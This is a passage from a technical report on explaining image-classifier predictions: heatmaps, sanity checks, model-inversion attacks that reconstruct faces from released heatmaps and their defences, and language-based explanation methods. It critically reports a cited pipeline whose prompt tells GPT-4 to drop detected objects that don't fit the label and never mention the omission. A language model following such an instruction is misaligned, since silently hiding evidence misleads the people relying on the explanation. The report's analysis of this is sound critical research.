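where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose the layer has two filters and four cells. The first filter responds to muzzles, with values of 4 at top left and 1 at top right. The second responds to grass, with 3 in both bottom cells. If their weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the weighted sums are 2, 0.5, −0.6 and −0.6. Setting the negative sums to zero gives a heatmap of 2, 0.5, 0 and 0. Because the maps have been added together, the heatmap doesn't show which filter produced each value, or that the top left value came from a muzzle.

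### Positions without contents

For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet has a 7 × 7 grid. At 8 bits per cell, the Grad-CAM heatmap takes 392 bits, more than the estimated 120 to 270 bits for a 20-word sentence. But it gives only locations, and the brightest patch could hold a dog's muzzle, a goat's horn or a fence post. An E of this kind may be faithful about where the evidence was, but it contains no claim about what is in the image that could be checked for truth. A reader also can't use it to find out what f predicted.

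Some critics think a heatmap explains too little even with the photograph underneath. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) shows one photograph with heatmaps for two labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and the two maps look essentially the same. She concludes that such a map shows only "where the network is looking". People normally see only the map for the predicted label, and Rudin warns that it can give them false confidence in both the explanation method and the classifier. In this report's terms, the maps lack contrastiveness because they support the predicted label no more than an absurd alternative.

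A defender of heatmaps can reply that the location of the heat is still useful. If the heat is on the lawn and not on the dog, f may be relying on the background, whatever the map for "flute" looks like. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) gives some support for this. It describes networks trained on images that contain both a shape and a digit, with one network trained to classify the shape and another the digit. The heatmaps highlighted whichever object determined the label.

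A heatmap is harder to interpret without the photograph. A bright bottom row could correspond to the lawn, the dog's paws or a photographer's watermark. The photograph's owner could help by outlining the animal and releasing one more number, such as "70% of the heat falls outside the animal". That would warn a reader who can't see the image that the classifier may be relying on the background. But someone has to look at the photograph to draw the outline, and the warning depends on the word "animal", which is not in the heatmap.

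### Picture or caption?

Heatmaps should work best when a classifier could have used only two things, each in a different part of the image. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) set up such a case in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, a paper mainly about measuring the influence of named concepts. They wrote a one-word caption on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks with different levels of noise, meaning how often a random word replaced the correct one. With 0% noise, every cab was captioned "cab", so a network could learn from the picture, the caption or both. With 100% noise, the captions were random and didn't help.

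Kim and colleagues tested each network on photographs without captions to find out whether it had learned to use the picture or the caption. If its accuracy stayed high, it had relied on the picture. The test results give an approximate right answer to compare with what people see in the heatmaps. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption.

Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged heatmaps from the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker was assigned one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two heatmap methods (integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their heatmaps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and gave a confidence rating.

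Workers could tell from the heatmaps which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or ranked the wrong one higher. Whenever one heatmap method led them to the right answer, the other did not. Workers marked themselves as very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

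This result weakens the reply to Rudin. The workers had the photographs and only had to compare two regions, yet they could not tell which one the network relied on. But the experiment covered only two heatmap methods, neither of them Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one, although people might manage that without working out what either network used. The workers may also have failed partly because they had to judge colour by eye. A program that added up the heat inside the caption would at least give the same answer every time, without showing anyone the photograph.

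### Maps that redraw the picture

Some heatmaps have the opposite problem, in that a reader can recognise the dog from the map alone. Guided backpropagation is the best-known method that produces them. It changes how the backward pass treats ReLU units, the parts of a network that output zero whenever their input is negative. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes it as a combination of ordinary backpropagation with an earlier method, DeconvNet. Suppose three units had inputs of 2, −1 and 3 on the forward pass, and the gradients 0.5, 0.7 and −0.4 arrive at them on the way back:

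| Method | What it lets through | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | Gradients at units with a positive input | 0.5, 0, −0.4 |
| DeconvNet | Positive gradients | 0.5, 0.7, 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive gradients at units with a positive input | 0.5, 0, 0 |

Repeating this at every layer removes all negative evidence. The resulting pixel-level map is much cleaner than an ordinary gradient map and often looks like a pencil drawing of the object.

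Nie and colleagues (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, concluded that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet produce clear pictures because they essentially recover part of the input image. They first analysed a three-layer convolutional network with random weights, which had learned nothing about dogs, and then more realistic networks. The recovery results from the altered ReLU step together with the network's local connections, in which each unit takes input from only a small patch. DeconvNet also needs max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. None of this depends on the label, so the maps for "dog" and "flute" look much alike. In their analysis, the ordinary gradient map does not recover the image in this way.

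A reader without the photograph can see the outline of a floppy-eared animal in such a map and say "dog". E is roughly true to the image, but the guess is no better evidence about f than a guess made from the highlighted photograph, because a network with random weights could have produced the same outline. If the image was withheld because it is private, the map also defeats that purpose by showing the outline.

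### Randomising the weights

By the same reasoning, if a heatmap explains what a trained classifier did, destroying what the classifier learned should change the heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two ways to test this.

The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the pixels. After each step, the tester makes a new heatmap of the same photograph and compares it with the original heatmap. For the second test, the tester trains a new network on images with shuffled labels, so that a photograph of a dog may be marked "teapot", and compares its heatmaps with those of the normal network. In both tests, a good method should produce clearly different maps. Adebayo and colleagues measured the difference using the rank correlation of the pixel scores, SSIM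 (a measure of visual similarity), and a comparison of the edges in the two maps.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of these methods, reports that the tests found guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM to be independent of the model's weights and training data. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail, so it also reproduces guided backpropagation's drawing of the image.

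*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* disputes this verdict, arguing that the result of the weight test depends on the images and the task. When a photograph shows one object on a plain background, for example, any heatmap may have little else to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything. On tasks with two objects in each image, ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, and the paper concludes that these tests give no reason to prefer either method. This is compatible with Nie and colleagues' analysis. The trained network could determine which object guided backpropagation draws, while the details of the drawing still come from the photograph. The heatmap would then show which object mattered, but its details would not be evidence of what f used.

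Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a vision transformer, which is a classifier that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. Randomising HiT's weights changed its maps a great deal, and the paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because the test only rules out methods whose maps don't depend on the weights, and a map can depend on them and still highlight the wrong place. For example, a gradient map with its positions scrambled by a fixed rule would pass just as easily as the original.

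### Bits per region

The numbers in most heatmaps have no unit, so a score of 0.8 in one map can't be compared with 0.8 in another. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) give each region a score in bits. They add noise to the network's intermediate feature maps and look for places where the network doesn't need a clean signal to make its prediction.

Let r be one value in a feature map, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over many images. The method replaces it with

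z = λr + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the signal passes through untouched, and at λ = 0 only noise gets through. An upper estimate of the information that z carries about r is

(λ²r² + (1 − λ)² − 1 − 2 ln(1 − λ)) / (2 ln 2) bits.

For r = 2, this gives 0 bits at λ = 0, about 1.2 bits at λ = 0.5 and about 4.9 bits at λ = 0.9. An optimiser then chooses λ for every position to keep f's confidence in "dog" high while letting through as few bits as possible. Adding up the bits at each position gives the heatmap.

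Schulz and colleagues compared their methods with ten others on the networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and theirs did best in five of six settings. Unlike most heatmaps, theirs also come with a guarantee that regions scoring close to zero are not necessary for the network's decision. The network may still have used those regions, however. If the dog's head and the lawn are each enough for f to predict "dog", the optimiser can save bits by masking the lawn with noise. The lawn then scores zero, although f may have relied on it when given the whole photograph.

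A reader can compare two heatmaps measured in bits without seeing either photograph. If one prediction needed 40 bits and another needed 400, the second used more of the image. But the bits only tell the reader how much information passes through the classifier, not what that information is.

### Rebuilding the photograph

Releasing a heatmap can put a private image at risk, even if the heatmap tells people little. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a service that reads a person's emotion from a photograph of their face. The service returns its confidence in each of six emotions, together with a heatmap. An attacker obtains both, perhaps from a breached server or a social media post, and wants to reconstruct the face. The attacker can also send images to the service and has a separate collection of similar photographs,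 but can't access the classifier's weights.

The attack has three steps:

1. Send each photograph in the collection to the service and save the confidences and heatmap that come back.
2. Train a network to reproduce each photograph from its confidences and heatmap, with the mean squared difference between pixels as the error.
3. Feed the victim's confidences and heatmap to this network.

The attack network begins with a transposed convolutional network, which expands a short list of numbers into an image. Zhao and colleagues tried several ways of adding the heatmap. Flattening it into a list of numbers helped least, because that loses the layout. A U-Net, which compresses the heatmap but also passes its spatial detail directly to the later layers, did better, and combining the two worked best.

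They tested the attack on 24,120 photographs of 115 people showing emotions, 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities, and 70,000 handwritten digits. To measure the loss of privacy, they trained a separate classifier to recognise the people in the original photographs and ran it on the reconstructions. For the emotion classifier, reconstructions made from the confidences and one heatmap were up to 33 times as likely to be recognised as those made from the confidences alone. For a classifier that identified celebrities, they were up to 2.4 times as likely. The heatmap probably added less there because a face recogniser's confidences already reveal a lot about who someone is, whereas six emotion scores reveal almost nothing.

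An obvious remedy for Rudin's complaint is to show a heatmap for every label, so that readers can compare "husky" with "flute". Zhao and colleagues tested how this affects privacy. The gain rose from 33 times to 39 times when the attacker had a Grad-CAM map for each emotion, and to 42 times when the attacker had the activation maps of the individual filters.

Withholding the heatmap doesn't fully solve the problem. The attacker can train a substitute classifier, make heatmaps from it, and train another network to predict the heatmap from the service's confidence scores. Using the predicted heatmap improved recognition by up to 2.15 times over the basic attack. Because the attacker computes this heatmap from the confidence scores, it adds no new information about the victim, so it must help the attack network make better use of the information already in those scores.

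These experiments favored the attacker in some ways. The researchers cropped the faces tightly and removed the backgrounds, so all the images had similar layouts. They also chose small classifiers whose Grad-CAM maps have 16 × 16 cells, about five times as many as ResNet's 7 × 7 grid. In *Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations* (2022), Jeong, Lee and colleagues ran the attack on ordinary photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. A second classifier gave the right label to 3.7% of the reconstructions made from confidences alone. Adding a Grad-CAM map raised this to 6.2%, and adding a gradient map raised it to 12.4%.

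How much a heatmap leaks depends on its type, but the two groups disagree about layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the units in proportion to their contributions. Zhao and colleagues found that LRP leaked the least of the four types they tested, and that gradients multiplied by pixel values leaked the most. In Jeong and colleagues' experiments, LRP leaked far more than gradients or Grad-CAM, and 26.9% of the ImageNet reconstructions got the right label. This may be because LRP has several versions, some of which in effect multiply by the pixel values too.

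### Adding noise to the heatmap

Jeong and colleagues also built a defence, GNIME, which alters each heatmap before its release. They train two networks against each other. An attack network learns to rebuild photographs from heatmaps, and a noise generator learns to change the heatmaps so that the attack fails. The generator minimises

D(e, ê) − λR(x, x̂),

where D is the mean squared difference between the original heatmap e and the altered one ê, and R is the mean squared difference between the photograph x and the attacker's reconstruction x̂. A larger λ puts more weight on defeating the attack. After training, the owner discards the attack network and keeps the generator.

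On celebrity faces, where reconstructions from the confidences alone were recognisable 2.2% of the time, the results were:

| Heatmap | Recognised, no defence | Recognised, random noise | Recognised, GNIME | Similarity after GNIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.5% | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 11.0% | 8.6% | 4.5% | 0.78 |
| LRP | 21.5% | 15.6% | 3.3% | 0.67 |

The random noise was as large on average as GNIME's changes, so the benefit comes from where GNIME puts its noise. In each case, Jeong and colleagues trained a new attack network on the altered heatmaps, as a real attacker would. GNIME removes most of the advantage the heatmap gives an attacker, but it can't make the attack any weaker than it would be with no heatmap, because the confidences still leak information.

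The last column shows how much the protection distorts the heatmaps. Jeong and colleagues multiplied each photograph by its original heatmap and by its altered one, then compared how the classifier represented the two results internally. A higher score means the two were more alike. Scores were lowest for faces and above 0.87 on the other three sets of images. An owner can also limit the amount of noise. Tightening the limit from 0.0040 to 0.0005 raised the similarity from 0.63 to 0.85 but weakened the protection.

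Jeong and colleagues say that even their most heavily altered heatmap looks hardly different from the original. If so, the attack network must depend largely on fine variations in the heatmap's scores that people do not notice. A heatmap can therefore hold enough detail to rebuild a face while showing a human reader only that something near the middle mattered. However, the similarity scores come from a classifier that had the photograph. They do not show whether people would draw the same conclusions from the altered map, or whether it is as faithful as the original.

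### Differentially private explanations

GNIME's protection was measured against particular attacks, and a better attack might get around it. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. A procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. This factor is about 7.4 for ε = 2 and about 1.6 for ε = 0.5. A common weaker version allows a small probability δ that the bound fails.

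*Interpretable and Differentially Private Predictions* (Harder, Bauer and Park, 2020) describes a classifier that meets the weaker version and explains its own predictions. It has a set of linear filters for each label, each of which multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. For a given image, one filter usually dominates, and that filter is the explanation the reader sees. For clothing, the filters look like rough prototypes of a coat or a sandal. During training, Harder and colleagues limit the influence of each image and add random noise to every update. They also compress the images to 300 numbers with a random projection, which leaves fewer weights to protect.

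The classifier identified 94.2% of handwritten digits correctly with ε = 2 and 91.8% with ε = 0.5, compared with 99% for an ordinary network without privacy. Privacy harmed the explanations more than the accuracy. At ε = 2 the filters were hard to read, and they became clearer only when Harder and colleagues removed the random projection and relaxed ε to 5.2. Ordinary heatmaps did not help, because those from a network trained with similar privacy had hardly any visible connection to the image.

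This guarantee covers the people whose images trained the classifier, not the person whose photograph is now being classified. Harder and colleagues assume that new images need no protection. If the guarantee also covered the new photograph, E would have to be almost equally likely whichever photograph f received. With ε = 0.5, no explanation could be more than about 1.6 times as likely for the dog on the lawn as for a goat or a blank wall. A reader would then learn almost nothing about the photograph from E, however well the explanation method worked.

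## Putting the classifier's reasons into words

Words can supply what a heatmap leaves out, and a reader can understand a phrase such as "floppy ears and a long muzzle" without seeing the photograph. But a captioning program could generate that phrase from the image without running f. For E to explain the prediction and not just describe the image, its words must be linked to the numbers inside f. Researchers have found several ways to make this link for classifiers trained only on images and labels.

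### Concept activation vectors

When f processes a photograph, each layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations. A list of m numbers is a point in a space with m dimensions. Kim and colleagues, who ran the picture-or-caption experiment, look for a direction in this space that matches a concept people can name. For "stripes", they proceed as follows:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
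2. Run them all through f and save the activations a at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the striped activations from the random ones.
4. Take the vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the striped side. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).

They then measure how fast the score h_c for label c changes as the activations move along v:

S(x) = ∇h_c(a) · v.

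Suppose the layer has two units, the gradient of the "zebra" score is (2, −1), and the CAV for stripes is (0.8, 0.6). Then S = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so a small step towards "stripes" raises the "zebra" score. The TCAV score is the share of a label's images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9, even if the effect in each photograph is small.

Any two sets of pictures produce some vector, even if the "concept" pictures are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with new random photographs. They keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of a network, this test rejected dots as a concept for zebras, despite their high score.

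On the networks trained with captions, the TCAV scores closely followed the approximate right answer, which people had been unable to work out from the heatmaps. For cabs, the score for the picture was high in every network. For cucumbers, both that score and the networks' accuracy on photographs without captions rose with the noise in the captions.

A TCAV score describes a whole label, so an owner can release it without revealing any one photograph. For a single prediction we could report S(x), but S measures how the classifier's output for a label would change if the image had more stripes, not whether it has any. S could be positive for "zebra" on a photograph of a plain brown horse, so an explanation built from S alone could list stripes that aren't in the image.

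### Recording why, what and where

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, start from units that f already has. Their "neurons" are the filters of a convolutional network. For each prediction, their program fills in a record with three kinds of entry:

- **Why:** the program uses layer-wise relevance propagation to pick the ten filters that contributed most to the output score.
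- **What:** an automatic annotator called MILAN finds the training images that excite each filter most and writes a short phrase for what they share, such as "gushes of water".
- **Where:** the program divides the filter's activation map into a 3 × 3 grid and lists the cells where the activation exceeds half its maximum, such as "bottom-right corner".

GPT-4, a large language model, turns the record into a few sentences without access to the photograph. For one image that the classifier labelled "lakeside", the text cites water in the lower half, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, and walkways at the bottom.

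The record gives the reader much of the information they would otherwise get from seeing the picture under a heatmap. Unlike a Grad-CAM map, it lists the filters separately and names each one. If the ten filters come from the last layer of ResNet18, which has 512, identifying them takes about 68 bits. Nine yes/no answers about position for each filter add at most 90 more. The total is at most about 158 bits, less than half the size of a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map. The names don't add to this count because MILAN writes them once per filter and they are the same for every photograph.

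Taking a filter's description from other images is also a weakness, because the description may not fit the current one. If a curled leaf activates a filter that MILAN has named "floppy ears", the record will contain "floppy ears, right", and the program has no step to catch the error.

### Testing the sentences

Wojciechowski and colleagues tested their explanations on ImageNet with a ResNet18 that was right only 41.4% of the time. They compared the explanations with captions from an image-captioning system and with text from NLX-GPT, a model trained to explain its answers about images. After reading each text, people either covered the parts of the image it mentioned with white rectangles, covered everything else, or chose up to five matching filters from a list of MILAN's phrases. The researchers then switched off the chosen filters.

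| Intervention | Label changed: captions | Label changed: NLX-GPT | Label changed: pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover what the text mentions | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| Show only what the text mentions | 80% | 84% | 66% |
| Switch off the matching filters | 20% | 19% | 66% |

With a good explanation, the label should change often in the first and last rows and rarely in the middle one. The pipeline did best in all three, but the label still changed two-thirds of the time when f saw only what the text mentioned, so the text is usually not sufficient for the classifier. The covering test also favors the pipeline somewhat, because its texts are longer and indicate where to put the rectangles.

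The filter test, which seems to be the strongest evidence of faithfulness, shows that the text preserves the identity of influential filters, but not that MILAN named them correctly. GPT-4 builds the pipeline's text from the same phrases that appear on the list. If MILAN had named the filters "A17" and "B4", people could have matched the names just as easily, and switching off those filters would have done the same damage.

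The instructions to GPT-4 have a more serious problem. They tell it to decide which detected objects do not fit the label, leave them out, and never mention the omission. Their example is the label "dentist" with a filter for "animal heads". But if f predicted "dentist" partly because of a filter for animal heads, the reader needs to know that. The instruction makes the text more convincing by removing signs that f may be relying on the wrong thing.

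### Text-To-Concept

Naming filters one at a time depends on each filter having a meaning. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, translate all of f's features at once. They use CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, whose training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. Let z be the activations that f computes for image x just before its last layer, and let C(x) be CLIP's vector for the same image. They fit a map A(z) = Wz + b that minimises the average of

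‖Wz + b − C(x)‖²

over the ImageNet training images. After that, A(z) lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. The similarity s between the image and a phrase is the cosine of the angle between A(z) and the phrase's vector. Fitting the map once is enough for any number of phrases, and nobody has to collect example photographs as they would for a CAV.

To explain a prediction, we can rank a bank of phrases by s and keep the top few. This ranking doesn't use the predicted label, so the top phrases tend to describe whatever is most visible. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives several examples from Text-To-Concept. For a prediction of "cat", it returned "cushions". For a prediction of "person", in an image that the classifier could give several labels, it returned "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel".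 A reader without that image would guess "car". The phrases may well be true of the image and even reflect information in f's features, but they don't explain why f output "person".

### TEXTER's synthetic images

Yamauchi and colleagues propose a method called TEXTER, which separates the features behind one label before it looks for words. It works in four steps:

1. Score each unit by its contribution to the label, using integrated gradients on the features instead of the pixels, with all zeros as the baseline.
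2. Keep the set U of the six units that contribute most.
3. Generate a new image x′, called a concept image, that maximises Σ_{j∈U} z_j(x′) − λR(x′), where z_j(x′) is unit j's activation on the new image and R is a penalty that discourages unnatural images.
4. Run x′ through f and the map A, and return the phrases closest to the result.

For the cat, this gave "whisker spots" instead of "cushions". For the person, it gave "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

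The phrases come from a bank of 130 for each label. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of them from the label alone, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, writes 30 from the photograph and the label. Both are told to avoid the label and to use at most three words per phrase.

Like the square of speckle that f labels "dog", the concept image may be sufficient for the classifier without being part of the photograph. Yamauchi and colleagues check that f gives it the original label, which makes it more plausible that the image contains what mattered to the classifier. The check doesn't guarantee this, because the optimiser can excite the six units with patterns that aren't in the photograph.

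Their results for ResNet-50 depend heavily on what they compare the phrases with:

| Test | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the concept image | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| Similarity to the photograph | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.311 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |

The similarity scores come from CLIP on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. TEXTER scores highest in the first row, but it selects phrases for their closeness to the concept image, which is nearly what that row measures. Text-To-Concept scores highest in the second row for a similar reason.

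The insertion and deletion tests are more independent. They use 100 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection whose images can contain several labelled objects. Another model, CLIPSeg, finds the region each phrase refers to, and the researchers insert or delete that region as in other masking tests. TEXTER did best on all five classifiers, though for ResNet-50 its insertion score was only 0.008 better than the score for random phrases. Text-To-Concept was no better than random phrases on that classifier. Yamauchi and colleagues admit that masking also can't distinguish between phrases that share a region, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern".

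### Phrases that raise the score

The same three researchers take a more direct approach in a later paper. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, describe FaithTrace, which treats every phrase as a direction in f's own features and asks whether that direction raises the label's score. It keeps Text-To-Concept's map A and the bank of 130 phrases. For a phrase t, the direction is the gradient of its similarity to the image,

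v_t = ∂s/∂z,

so a small step along v_t makes the features look more like t to CLIP. The phrase's directional score is

∇h_c(z) · v_t / ‖v_t‖,

and FaithTrace returns the phrases with the highest scores. This is the sensitivity S of a concept activation vector, except that the direction comes from a phrase instead of from example photographs.

For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, the two older methods returned "feeding on ground" and "birdseed", which would suit many birds. FaithTrace returned "orange mottled plumage". On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the top three phrases for each ResNet-50 prediction scored as follows:

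| Phrases chosen by | Mean directional score | Share with a negative score | Confidence gained moving towards the phrase | Confidence lost moving away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.040 | 83% | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.007 | 46% | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| TEXTER | 0.021 | 34% | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| FaithTrace | 0.049 | 8% | 0.032 | 0.048 |

For the last two columns, Yamauchi and colleagues moved z by six step sizes, from 1% to 32% of its length, and added up the changes in confidence. Confidence here means how far the predicted label is ahead of the second-ranked label, on a scale from 0 to 1.

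FaithTrace picks the phrases with the highest directional score, so no other method that picks from the same bank can beat it in the first column. The last two columns measure larger steps along the same direction, which is nearly the same test, so FaithTrace was very likely to lead there too. The absolute numbers are more informative than the ranking. Even summed over all six steps, the drop in ResNet-50's confidence from moving away from FaithTrace's phrases averaged less than 0.05. The phrases therefore name things that push the score in the right direction, but the prediction barely depends on any one of them. For DINO ViT-S/8, a vision transformer, the drop was larger, about 0.40. On that classifier, TEXTER's phrases had a slightly lower mean score than Text-To-Concept's.

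The first row is also odd because 83% of phrases chosen at random from the bank lower the predicted label's score, even though the bank was written for that label. We would expect most typical features of a dog to raise the "dog" score. The formula may explain this. Up to scale, and before W maps it back into f's features, the direction is t − s·i, where t and i are the unit vectors for the phrase and the image. Suppose s = 0.25, a step along i raises the "dog" score by 1.2, and a step along t raises it by 0.2. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.25 × 1.2 = −0.1. Moving towards the phrase raises the score, but the direction also moves away from a photograph that already looks very much like a dog, which lowers it more. If this is right, the share of negative scores should fall when the image supports f's label less strongly. On 100 misclassified photographs, it fell to 71%. A negative score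 is therefore weak evidence that a phrase played no part in the prediction.

### The bullfrog's ribbit

For a photograph of an American bullfrog, Text-To-Concept returned "distinctive ribbit sound", which a photograph cannot show. The phrase was in the bank even though the instructions asked for visual features, and it probably matched because CLIP learned from captions, which mention ribbits alongside pictures of frogs. TEXTER returned "croaking near water", which is typical of bullfrogs, but the photograph does not clearly show water. FaithTrace returned "basking on rocks", and the rocks are visible.

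The directional scores of these phrases were −0.028, 0.110 and 0.471. The score of 0.110 is worrying because it counts in favor of a phrase about water that may not be in the photograph. Like S(x) for the brown horse, the directional score estimates how more water would change the prediction, but it doesn't measure whether there is any. If there is none, a reader who has only the text will imagine a pond, a mistake that anyone looking at the photograph would spot at once.

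One remedy is to have a vision-language model check each phrase against the photograph before release, as with the yes/no questions behind the Visual Fidelity score. Phrases that fail shouldn't simply be deleted, because some of them are among the best explanations. In one of TEXTER's examples, a classifier labelled a water snake "stick insect", and the method returned "slender antennae", though there is no insect in the photograph. Yamauchi and colleagues think the classifier mistook twig-like fragments in the background for an insect's limbs. If so, the phrase accurately describes what f responded to, even though it is false of the image. The reader should get both facts, for example "f responded as if there were antennae, but there are none".

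A similar case shows how hard it is to confirm such a diagnosis. A classifier labelled a jay "little blue heron", and FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that a spurious background correlation drove the prediction. They may be right, but the bank contained phrases written for "little blue heron", and a wetland direction would probably raise the heron score for almost any photograph. Replacing the jay's background and running the classifier again would test whether the background was responsible.

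### Do the features have names?

All of these methods assume that a filter or direction inside f corresponds to something people have a word for. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examined this assumption for concept activation vectors and found three ways a vector's name can mislead.

A vector fitted to one concept can be entangled with another, meaning that it also separates images with and without the other concept. If the striped examples are mostly red, the "striped" vector may represent both stripes and red, and its TCAV score will then mix the two effects. A vector can also depend on position. Examples with stripes on the left can produce a vector for "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. Vectors for the same concept in different layers also may not represent the same thing in f. Two such vectors are consistent if, for every image,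 adding one to the earlier layer and running the network forward gives the same result as adding the other to the later layer. Nicolson and colleagues show that this condition generally fails, so a TCAV score describes one layer and not the whole classifier.

Nicolson and colleagues re-examined the use of concept vectors for a melanoma classifier and found that entanglement made the explanations impossible to interpret. The choice of negative examples also greatly affected what a vector meant. They suggest three precautions rather than giving up the method: fitting vectors in several layers, checking that related concepts are related in the expected way, and plotting where in the image a vector responds.

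Individual units can be even harder to name. When Yamauchi and colleagues made TEXTER's concept images directly from the features of ViT, a vision transformer, only 11% received the original label. They then added a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the features as a longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, so that each number is more likely to represent one pattern. This raised the figure to 99% for ViT but lowered it from 79% to 48% for one of the convolutional networks.

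In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) asked 21 volunteers whether the names given to filters fit, using results for eight photographs. Their pipeline resembles the one from 2024, but GPT-4o, which accepts images, names the five most relevant filters of the classifier VGG16 from pictures that excite them. The volunteers agreed that the name described a pattern common to the pictures in 94% of cases for the most relevant filter and in 70% to 77% for the other four. Most of the filters therefore had a recognisable theme. But the volunteers saw only the pictures that excited a filter most, and a filter that responds strongly to wooden sticks may respond moderately to many other things.

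Sometimes a name fits but is too vague to help the reader much. In the 2024 pipeline, for example, phrases about "straight features" may be accurate, but they appear in the explanations for "lakeside", "volcano", "library" and "cradle".

### Does the translation add anything?

The methods also assume that the model turning features into text adds nothing to them. Moayeri and colleagues restricted their map to the form Wz + b because a more flexible map could change what the features mean. They have some evidence that this map works. On a set of photographs with labelled attributes, similarity to the attribute's name ranked a photograph with the attribute above one without it about 80% of the time. They also took the vectors that three classifiers use to score each label, mapped them into CLIP's space and had a language model turn them into captions. People judged that the caption described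 the right label in over 92% of cases.

This shows that the map carries information across, but not that f used that information. Even a linear map can add content, because it learns whatever helps it predict CLIP's vectors. Suppose f detects muzzles but not ears. In the training photographs, long muzzles and floppy ears often appear on the same dogs, so the map can turn f's muzzle signal into CLIP's signal for "floppy ears". The explanation would then mention ears that f never detected. If the dog does have floppy ears, even a reader who can see the photograph would be unable to spot the error.

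Language models add content more openly. Annotators compared the 2024 pipeline's texts with the underlying records and found that 8% of GPT-4's texts and 46% of those by Llama 3 70B, an open model, contained information that was not in the record. They also found important omissions in 44% of GPT-4's texts and 64% of Llama's. In one explanation for "volcano", GPT-4 took a filter for gushing water and suggested that the water "could be interpreted as lava", although the record did not mention lava.

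LLEXICORP gives the language model the photograph, which helps keep the explanation true to the image but leaves the model more room to invent reasons. In a photograph that VGG16 labelled "cheeseburger", GPT-4o had named the third most relevant filter after parallel wooden sticks. GPT-4o identified French fries in the highlighted area and wrote that they support the label because people often eat them with cheeseburgers. The photograph does contain fries, but all we know about f is that a filter responded to stick-like shapes, so the connection with cheeseburgers may come entirely from GPT-4o.

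One instruction in Kůr and colleagues' system allows GPT-4o to name things that are absent. If the highlighted region shows a camel on grass and the filter's name is "sand", GPT-4o should report sand as the recognised concept, because camels often stand on sand. That might be a fair guess about what f learned, but a reader without the photograph would picture a desert. The volunteers agreed in 83% of cases that the final summary added nothing to the descriptions of the individual filters. This result supports only the summarising step, since a summary can accurately repeat an invented reason. They agreed in only 61% of cases that the descriptions identified the highlighted areas.

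In nearly all of these systems, the model that writes the text is also given the predicted label, so it can make almost any prediction sound reasonable. One way to measure this, adapted from the weight-randomisation test for heatmaps, is to replace f's weights with random ones, keep the photograph and the label fixed, and generate the text again. Any reason that still sounds good came from the language model or the phrase bank, not from f. A classifier that bases its decision on the text would not have this problem.

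## Classifying from the explanation alone

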